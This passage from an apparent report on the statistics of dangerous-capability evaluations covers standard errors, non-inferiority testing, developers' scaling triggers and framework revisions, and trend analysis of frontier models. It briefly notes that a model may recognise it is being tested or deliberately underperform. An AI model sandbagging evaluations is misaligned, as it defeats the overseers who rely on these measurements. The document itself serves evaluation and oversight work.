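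The effect can be larger in real tests. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, while clustering them by passage gave 1.34. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

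Repeated attempts at the same task also form a cluster, so ten attempts at each of 200 tasks give 200 groups of related results rather than 2,000 independent ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported z of 2.6 should be between about 1.0 and 1.6.

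### When successes are rare

The usual formula for a standard error fails when a model never succeeds. With no successes in 20 attempts it gives √(0 × 1/20) = 0, as if the evaluator knew for certain that the model couldn't do the task. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the evaluator can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

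p(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts without a success | Highest true rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 20 or more attempts, 3/n approximates the bound well. The bound applies only to what the evaluator sampled, so twenty attempts at one task can bound the success rate on that task but provide little evidence about a similar task with a different weakness to exploit.

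A success rate of a few percent can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success, while an evaluation with 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing none.

Small counts also make it hard to tell whether an ability is new. If the old state failed all 20 attempts, the new state would need at least five successes in 20 for the difference to be significant. Two or three successes would show that the new state can do the task, but not that the old one couldn't.

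### Three in ten and six in ten

The two Mythos Preview results mentioned earlier, 3 of 10 attempts and 6 of 10, come from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first result in April 2026, when no other model had completed all the steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the second in May, for a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI commented that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of a model, even without a new release.

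AISI published no significance test for this difference, so the calculations here use its counts. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would split the nine successes between two sets of 10 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. That probability is about 0.37, so these counts alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint is more capable. It would have needed 9 successes in 10 attempts for the difference to be significant.

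The test had little chance of detecting a gain. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each checkpoint would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each. That could take a lot of compute, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

AISI has other evidence of a gain. The newer checkpoint finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier one had never finished it. This difference would not be significant by itself either (p ≈ 0.21 if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts), but it also favours the newer checkpoint. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It found the newer checkpoint much stronger than the earlier one and about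 seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The index includes AISI's networks, so it isn't fully independent evidence, and not every benchmark covered both checkpoints. Still, the pooled results make a real gain much more likely than the counts of 3 and 6 do.

Counting only complete attacks also discards information. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, against 22 for the earlier Mythos checkpoint. Its best attempt reached step 28, according to the blog post *How good is Mythos?*. An evaluator who recorded only completions would have seen a jump from 0% to 30%, although the older model had already come close to finishing. Comparing the number of steps completed in each attempt is usually a more sensitive test, provided that the evaluator treats each attempt as one observation. The steps form a chain, so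 their results are not independent.

### Showing that a model is no more capable

A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the two Mythos checkpoints are equally capable. If a non-significant difference were enough to declare a model no more dangerous, a developer could pass by running a test too small to detect an increase in capability. A developer that wants to rely on an earlier safety finding should have to show that any increase is smaller than a stated amount.

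A non-inferiority test does this. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a higher score is the worse outcome, so the evaluator tests whether the new state exceeds the old one by less than a margin M. With d for the measured difference, the new state passes at 95% confidence if

d + 1.645 × SE < M

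The evaluator reverses the burden of proof of an ordinary test by assuming that the model has become more capable by at least M unless the data rule this out. A small or noisy test increases the error, which makes the model more likely to fail.

In the earlier example, a model solved 33 of 100 tasks before a training run and 34 after it, gaining five tasks and losing four. The difference is 1 point and the paired standard error is 3.0, so the upper limit is 1 + 1.645 × 3.0 ≈ 5.9 points. The later checkpoint would therefore pass with a margin of 6 points but not with a margin of 5. An evaluator who had kept only the totals would have to use the unpaired standard error of 6.7 points, which raises the upper limit to 12.

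The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be easy to pick one that the model passes. The margin should be based on the danger, such as the largest increase that would leave the existing safeguards adequate. Small increases can still add up. If five successive checkpoints each pass against the one before with a margin of 3 points, the total increase can be almost 15 points. Comparing every checkpoint with the same early state prevents this.

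Power is the chance that a test will detect a change of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

V is the variance of the task-by-task differences, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 970 independent questions. Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. For the comparison on 200 tasks, this is about 7.5 points, and the test would miss a true gain of 3 points about four times in five.

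The calculation for a non-inferiority test is similar, with M in place of δ and 1.645 in place of 1.96. If the two states are equally capable and disagree on 15% of tasks, an 80% chance of passing requires about 370 tasks with a margin of 5 points and about 2,300 with a margin of 2 points. Many cyber and biology tests are much smaller, so a developer may be unable to show that a model is no more capable even when that is true. The developer can then add tasks, repeat attempts, or treat the model as more capable. Developers face the same difficulty under the European Union's rule that, for some purposes, a model's scores must be no higher than a reference model's.

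Official guidance covers only part of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to consider statistical power when they choose a benchmark, but excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has a section on analysing and reporting results, but describes its practices as preliminary. Kaplan (2026) provides a closer model for non-inferiority testing, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts that method. Kaplan set limits in advance for how much two versions could differ and still count as equivalent, and compared two samples from the same model to check that the test found no difference where none existed.

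### Many checkpoints and many tests

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one comparison. If a developer compares ten checkpoints with a baseline on 12 tests each, it makes 120 comparisons and should expect about six significant differences even if nothing has changed. With m independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 26% for six comparisons.

Comparisons that share a model aren't independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair, for six comparisons in total. At least one difference was significant in 19% of the simulations, which is less than the 26% for independent comparisons but nearly four times the intended 5%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about 4%. In the study of six real models, only three of the five significant differences remained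 significant after correction. One of these three was not significant under a different but equally defensible analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

The correction makes real gains easier to miss. With 120 comparisons, a difference must reach a z of about 3.5 to be significant, so the gain from 30 to 44 tasks would no longer qualify. The smallest gain that the 200-task test can reliably detect rises from 7.5 points to about 12. A false alarm may lead to another round of testing, but a missed gain may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It therefore makes sense to follow up any difference that is significant before correction, and to require a stricter standard before announcing a new ability.

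The follow-up should use fresh attempts and, if possible, new tasks. A checkpoint that stands out among ten was probably lucky as well as capable, so its first score will tend to overstate the gain. Every later checkpoint is compared with the same baseline, so if the old state scored low by chance, all ten will seem to have improved, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore make more attempts with the old state than with any single later checkpoint.

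## Baselines before scaling: earlier models and the trend they set

Developers can't run a full dangerous capability evaluation on every checkpoint, so they need a rule for deciding when a new model needs one. The rule compares the new model with the last one they tested fully, which serves as the reference state. Developers have measured the difference in compute, calendar time and test scores, and now rely more on their own judgement. A developer with several earlier models can also use the trend across them as a reference, by predicting the next model's score and comparing the prediction with the actual score.

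### Effective compute

Developers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. The count alone understates progress, because a better algorithm or better data can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. If the old training method would need 1.5 times as many operations as the new one to reach the same performance, the new method has an efficiency of 1.5. A developer can estimate this figure by training small models with both methods. Between two models, effective compute then grows by

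growth = (new compute / old compute) × efficiency

Suppose a developer has promised a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Its new model uses 3 times the compute of the last fully evaluated model, with a method that is 1.5 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times, so the developer must run a full evaluation, although actual compute has only tripled.

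The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. With an efficiency of 1.3, growth would be 3.9 times and the developer could skip the evaluation. If the estimate from the small models is a range of 1.2 to 1.8, growth is between 3.6 and 5.4 times, and a cautious developer would treat the trigger as passed. Efficiency can also vary by subject. New training data might double a model's efficiency at programming without changing it at biology, and a single average would then hide a large change in cyber ability.

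The developer also has to measure growth from the last model it fully evaluated, not the last one it trained. Otherwise, two successive 2.5-fold increases would each stay under a fourfold trigger, although together they make a 6.25-fold increase.

Effective compute works less well for changes made after pre-training. Reinforcement learning, new tools and longer reasoning can raise a model's ability without much extra training compute. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements increasingly come from changes like these. Developers therefore paired the compute trigger with a time limit.

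### Anthropic's triggers from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The testing was meant to include a safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level.

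A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept these promises, and it lists the shortfalls on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations had finished three days late, and the company lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush elicitation. In one domain, the evaluations had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had no technique for confidently predicting how much more compute would bring a model to the danger level. Anthropic judged the risk minimal at the time because it saw capabilities improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

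Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements also triggered an assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements by elapsed time because it had no better metric. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, could order an assessment at other times. Version 2.2 (2025) was the last to include the fourfold trigger.

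Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, has no compute multiple. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its deployed models together. Between reports, if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any in the most recent one, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

The reference state has since changed again. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic compares a newly released model with all models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) or elsewhere.

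Suppose a Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases B, which is significantly more capable, and analyses it in a system card. A month later it releases C, which is slightly better than B. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have to discuss C separately, since C is far ahead of A. Under version 3.4 it would not, because B is now the reference. The change avoids repeating nearly the same analysis, but it also lets the reference move up with each system card, so the comparison remains meaningful only if the later analyses are as thorough as the first.

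Neither version defines "significantly" numerically. This has an advantage over effective compute, since Anthropic can account for any source of improvement, including new tools. But an outsider can't verify that Anthropic applied the rule correctly. The scope is also narrower than in 2023, because the rule doesn't apply to a model still in training until Anthropic deploys it, publicly or internally.

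### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with compute multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation with every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies later changed to descriptions in words:

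| Developer | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or three months (2023), later six months (2024) | A release significantly more capable than all models already publicly analysed (version 3.4, July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards (version 2, April 2025) |
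| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (version 3.0, September 2025) |

The later triggers use different reference states. Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare a model with earlier models, whereas OpenAI compares it with a danger threshold and the safeguards already in place. Under OpenAI's rule, a large improvement would not require a new assessment if the model clearly remained below every threshold, but a small improvement near a threshold would. This rule directs effort to the most dangerous models, but the developer has to know roughly how capable a model is before deciding whether to evaluate it.

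The early multiples are easier to compare when converted into time. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold. At a steady pace, k-fold growth then takes 12 × log k / log 9 months. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year rather than 18, because growth compounds.

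| Trigger | Time to reach it at 9-fold annual growth | At 81-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

On these illustrative figures, Anthropic's six-month limit would normally have come before its fourfold compute trigger. The trigger would have come first only if progress sped up, which is when an evaluator most needs to test more often. A Risk Report every three to six months could still keep up with the faster pace if Anthropic stayed near three months or published extra analyses when models improved quickly.

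### Revisions that readers could miss

Critics say that developers have loosened such rules without making the changes clear. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks with the developers' accounts of what they had changed. It traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of versions. Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

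Eight of the pairs came with a published account of the revision. In these pairs, 64% of the material changes were silent under a strict standard, which requires the account to identify the change and its direction. Under a lenient standard, which counts a change as silent only if the account fails to mention even the kind of commitment affected, 30% were silent. For changes to triggers and thresholds, 60% were silent under the strict standard and 18% under the lenient one. Developers usually acknowledged that they had revised their triggers or thresholds, but often did not say how.

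Zhu classes the disappearance of Anthropic's fourfold trigger as a partly announced weakening, because Anthropic described the new reporting schedule in its post about version 3.0 but never said there that it had dropped the trigger. Zhu does not count the commitment as fully removed, because the regular Risk Reports partly replace the old assessments.

Some revisions change the baseline itself. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI substantially accelerating AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions, but the new wording no longer specifies a period to measure from or gives an example of a substantial acceleration.

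Anthropic also changed which models it compares its internal models with. Under version 3.0, it included an internal model in a Risk Report if the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Under version 3.4, it compares the internal model with models covered by a prior Risk Report, which can include unreleased models. Zhu found that a change to this comparison group in version 3.1 appeared in Anthropic's redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, but in neither of the two written summaries. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, and it has done so for every revision since May 2025 except the large rewrite of February 2026.

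A footnote in OpenAI's second framework says that models distilled (trained to imitate a larger model), fine-tuned or quantized from a model below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The twelve-item change log doesn't mention this footnote, although fine-tuning can give a model a dangerous ability. By contrast, the South Korean company Naver announced a change to its evaluation schedule in a press release. It had aimed to evaluate its models quarterly, or sooner if performance increased sixfold, and the release said it was replacing the performance criterion.

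The study has important limits. Claude models made by Anthropic did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed but less well on whether the developer had announced it. On the strict standard, weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%), but on the lenient standard the difference nearly disappeared. The results are therefore better evidence that revisions are hard to follow than that developers deliberately hide unfavourable ones, and Zhu does not claim to know the developers' motives.

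Anthropic says it rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because one company can't keep the overall risk low by itself. If it paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that the field is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The second reason is more relevant to the triggers, because a fixed multiple is useful only if it tracks what models can do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place promises that a company won't keep. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

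### Predicting the next model from the earlier ones

Developers use triggers to decide when to evaluate a model, and they can also use the trend across earlier models to predict the result. The evaluator fits a line through the earlier models' scores, extends it to the new model and calculates the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. A large positive residual means that the new model has improved more than expected from the trend.

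The evaluator can plot capability against either effective compute or release date. A model that is better only because its developer trained it for longer should fall on the trend line in the compute chart, but may be far above the one in the date chart. The compute chart is better for showing whether a training run produced something unusual, and the date chart is better for showing whether safeguards have less time to catch up.

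The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Other abilities were harder to predict. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

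A prediction has a margin of error even if the trend continues. For a straight line through n models, its standard error is

SE(prediction) = s · √[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where s is how far the earlier models typically fall from the line, x is the new model's position on the horizontal axis, and x̄ is the average position of the earlier models. The last term grows as the evaluator extends the line further beyond the data.

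A new model's distance from the trend line means little unless the developer also reports how widely the earlier models' scores scatter around that line. Suppose a developer has released eight models three months apart and releases a ninth three months later. If the earlier scores typically fall 1.5 points from the line, the standard error of the prediction for the ninth is about 1.9 points. With only eight earlier models, a 95% interval extends about 2.45 standard errors on each side, or 4.7 points. If the earlier scores typically fall 2 points from the line, the interval extends 6.2 points on each side. A ninth model that scores 5.8 points above the line would be surprising with the smaller scatter but not with the larger.

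### Abilities that appear suddenly

Extending a trend line also assumes that ability grows smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) challenged this assumption. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with numbers of a few digits, and accuracy then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

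Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often creates the jump. If a model gets each part of an answer right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all k parts are right, the success rate is about pᵏ. This rate can stay near zero for a long time while p improves steadily.

The same effect can occur in a cyber evaluation. The Last Ones, the AISI network described earlier, has 32 steps. The table shows what would happen if a model had the same chance of completing each step and stopped at its first failure:

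| Chance of completing each step | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

An evaluator who made ten attempts at each stage and counted only complete attacks would probably see none in the first two rows, then see the ability appear suddenly in the third or fourth. Tracking the average number of steps completed would have let the evaluator see the improvement much earlier. The exact figures would differ in practice because real steps vary in difficulty.

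Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by scoring GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits needed correcting, which made the improvement much smoother. When they added more test questions, even the smaller models had some success on the original all-or-nothing measure. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for near misses.

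But attackers also gain nothing from an attack that nearly succeeds. A model that completes half of an attack on average may be of little use by itself, while one that finishes the attack in half of its attempts is very dangerous. The danger can therefore jump even if the underlying skill improves gradually, though the reply offers a way to anticipate the jump.

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's training loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous metrics. Such metrics therefore give earlier warning of some abilities, but perhaps not all.

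In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times at each size, changing only the random seed. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. The share that had learned it changed gradually as the models grew. But anyone who trained only one model of each size could see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

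Each explanation implies a different limit on how far apart evaluations can be. If some abilities have true thresholds, a dangerous one could appear anywhere between two evaluations, so the developer needs short intervals and a generous buffer. If most jumps come from the metric, the developer can leave longer gaps as long as it uses partial credit and enough attempts to detect rare successes. If random seeds matter, even a smaller model that clearly lacks the ability is weak evidence about the next model, because the smaller model might have had the ability with a different seed. The developer would then have to test each large model it trains, and could use repeated small runs only to estimate the odds that the ability appears.

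*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) provides some evidence about how far ahead developers can predict new abilities. The researchers fine-tuned small models on tasks at which the models had been guessing. Fine-tuning made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and from this pattern the researchers could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability without fine-tuning. Anthropic's old interval was also fourfold, but a method that works in some cases on ordinary language tests would not justify relying on that gap when evaluating models for weapons or cyber attack capabilities.

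Anthropic's position has become more cautious. In 2024 it justified its lack of a buffer partly on the grounds that models improve smoothly. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says its misalignment assessment is limited by the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

An evaluator can ask whether the trend has become steeper, rather than whether one model is above it. Anthropic did this in the "capability trajectory" section of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, to find out whether AI was starting to speed up AI research, which its policy treats as a danger in itself.

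The measure starts with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, like θ and b in the capability formula above. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of this part of the card, Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined its own results with Epoch's public data, but the two sets overlap little, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

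Anthropic then plotted the scores against time and fitted two straight lines, which meet at an earlier model called the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means that the rate of progress has stayed the same, and a ratio of 2 means that the rate has doubled. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the card, reports a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview.

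This range is wide partly because the result depends on the breakpoint. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier leading models, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5.8 points represent about five months of progress. In a simplified version of the calculation, the breakpoint model lies exactly on the old line and Mythos Preview arrives T years later. The new slope is then 13.6 + 5.8/T, and the ratio is

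R = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

The same five-month lead looks like a near quadrupling of the pace if it arose in two months, and like a modest acceleration if it arose over a year. These simplified figures are not Anthropic's, but they show that the choice of breakpoint alone can produce a range about this wide. A breakpoint close to the newest model also leaves little data for the second line. At the extreme, that line connects just two models, and any error in the newest score directly changes the ratio.

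That score was unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. In the capability formula, a rise from 95% to 99% on a benchmark implies as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 84%. Near the top of the scale, a few ambiguous or faulty questions can therefore change the estimate a lot. Adding more easy benchmarks would not reduce the uncertainty much, and Anthropic had few hard ones.

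An upward bend doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic attributed this one to human research, not help from AI, and concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. According to the summary, the company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 lies above 2, but the company treats a doubling of progress as dangerous only if AI plausibly caused much of it, so the attribution mattered more to the decision than the slope did.

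The evidence behind the attribution is hard for outsiders to weigh. Anthropic's automated research tasks could not settle the question, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of all of them. The company also surveyed 18 employees, one of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and described examples of its shortcomings compared with Anthropic's own researchers. The survey and examples suggest that the model could not do a researcher's whole job. But AI can speed up research without replacing anyone, and a trend line alone can't separate AI's contribution from that of new ideas or more compute.

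### What later models added

Claude Opus 4.7, the next model in Anthropic's Opus series, returned to the earlier trend. Anthropic had fitted a line to eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the error of the historical trend. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted this assessment and inferred that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to improve the next Opus model.

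This is weak evidence about acceleration. Anthropic may have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its researchers could make much use of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was also not the company's strongest model, so it doesn't affect the slope ratio, which uses only models that set a new record. Opus 4.8 doesn't affect the ratio either, because it does not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, according to its May 2026 system card (Anthropic, 2026). Using only record-setting models makes sense for tracking the most dangerous capabilities, but it favours models whose scores were high by chance, and ordinary results afterwards can't pull the trend line back down.

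METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval is narrower than Anthropic's April range, and even its low end indicates a substantial acceleration. The period since October 2025 covers about a year of models, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026, so the estimate doesn't depend on Mythos Preview alone.

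METR also reached a different conclusion about the cause, attributing most of the speed-up as of October 2026 to AI. It was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the speed-up by scaling up training compute faster. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic said in April, since METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time. But outsiders can't fully check the estimate. In a response published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster.

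An estimate of 1.9 is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the two figures use different baselines. METR compared progress with the rate before October 2025. Anthropic requires a doubling of both the rate it would expect and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If progress was uneven before October 2025, the fastest earlier stretch would be a higher baseline than the average, and the ratio would be lower. In February, Anthropic had used a simpler baseline, the progress of 2018–2024. It revised the definition in April to clarify that it meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

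The policy also allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. On 10 November the company said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain.

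The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about a trend, but which one counts could affect what Anthropic has to do. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Read literally, this requirement would not apply to a report on Mythos 5.2 if the company has met the threshold but the model has not.

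## Baselines before fine-tuning: was the ability new or already there?

An evaluator can also compare a model with its earlier state to find out whether fine-tuning gave it a dangerous ability or the ability was already there. The natural reference state is the base model, but base models are hard to test. A base model may respond to a question about a virus with five more questions, or give a correct answer in a form that the grader doesn't recognise, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

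Researchers have prompted base models in different ways. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, showed each base checkpoint eight solved examples before every question, because the checkpoints could not reliably follow instructions, and tested the fine-tuned models without examples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the base and fine-tuned models the same prompt with no examples, so that the prompt could not account for any difference. As a result, their base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

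Giving the base and fine-tuned models identical prompts keeps prompt differences from affecting the comparison, but it tends to understate what the base model can do. An evaluator who wants to call an ability new should use the base model's best score under any reasonable prompt, because a single prompt that draws the ability out of the base model refutes the claim.

### Acquired, elicited and suppressed abilities

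Fine-tuning can teach a model something it could not do before, make an existing ability easier to elicit, or suppress an ability by training the model to refuse.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Before | After | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability acquired | Fails even with good prompts and many attempts | Succeeds | Try harder to elicit the ability from the earlier state |
| Ability made easier to elicit | Succeeds rarely, or only with a careful prompt | Succeeds readily | Compare both states over many attempts |
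| Ability suppressed | Succeeds | Refuses | Test a version that doesn't refuse |

One round of fine-tuning can have all of these effects. A developer might train a model on laboratory manuals, conversations and refusals of weapons requests. The manuals could teach it a new technique, the conversations could help it explain techniques it already knew, and the refusals could train it to withhold both. The change in the overall score would show only the net effect.

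An evaluator can never prove that an ability is new. A language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so in principle even a very weak model could produce a correct one. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of success is above a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. Its tests used 256 attempts per question. If all 256 fail, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1.2%. A careful report would say, for example, that the success rate rose from below 1.2% to 40% with a stated kind of elicitation, rather than that the ability is new.

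A lower score doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability, as the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers showed. If light training or a different prompt quickly restores the old score, fine-tuning only suppressed the ability. A later version of the model may also recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately underperform.

### Results before and after safety training

To separate ability from refusal, developers can test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous requests. Each version suits a different question:

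| Version tested | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Did pre-training already produce the ability? | Hard to elicit |
| Helpful-only model | What could the model do for someone who got past its refusals? | May differ from the released model in more than its refusals |
| Safety-trained model | What does the released model do for someone who simply asks? | A low score can hide a strong ability |

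Suppose the helpful-only version of a model solves 45% of a set of virology tasks and the safety-trained version solves 4%. For the next model, the figures are 60% and 4%. A developer that published only the safety-trained results would report no change, although anyone who got past the refusals would now get more help. If the next model instead scored 45% and 30%, its ability would be the same but its refusals would be much weaker, and a developer that published only the helpful-only results would miss this. Developers should therefore report both results for every model, using the same tasks and harness.

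Counting refusals separately helps, but it doesn't replace the helpful-only test. If a safety-trained model refuses 80 of 100 tasks and solves 9 of the other 20, its 45% success rate on those 20 may not match its underlying success rate on all 100. The model probably refuses the most dangerous tasks, and these may be harder or easier than the rest.

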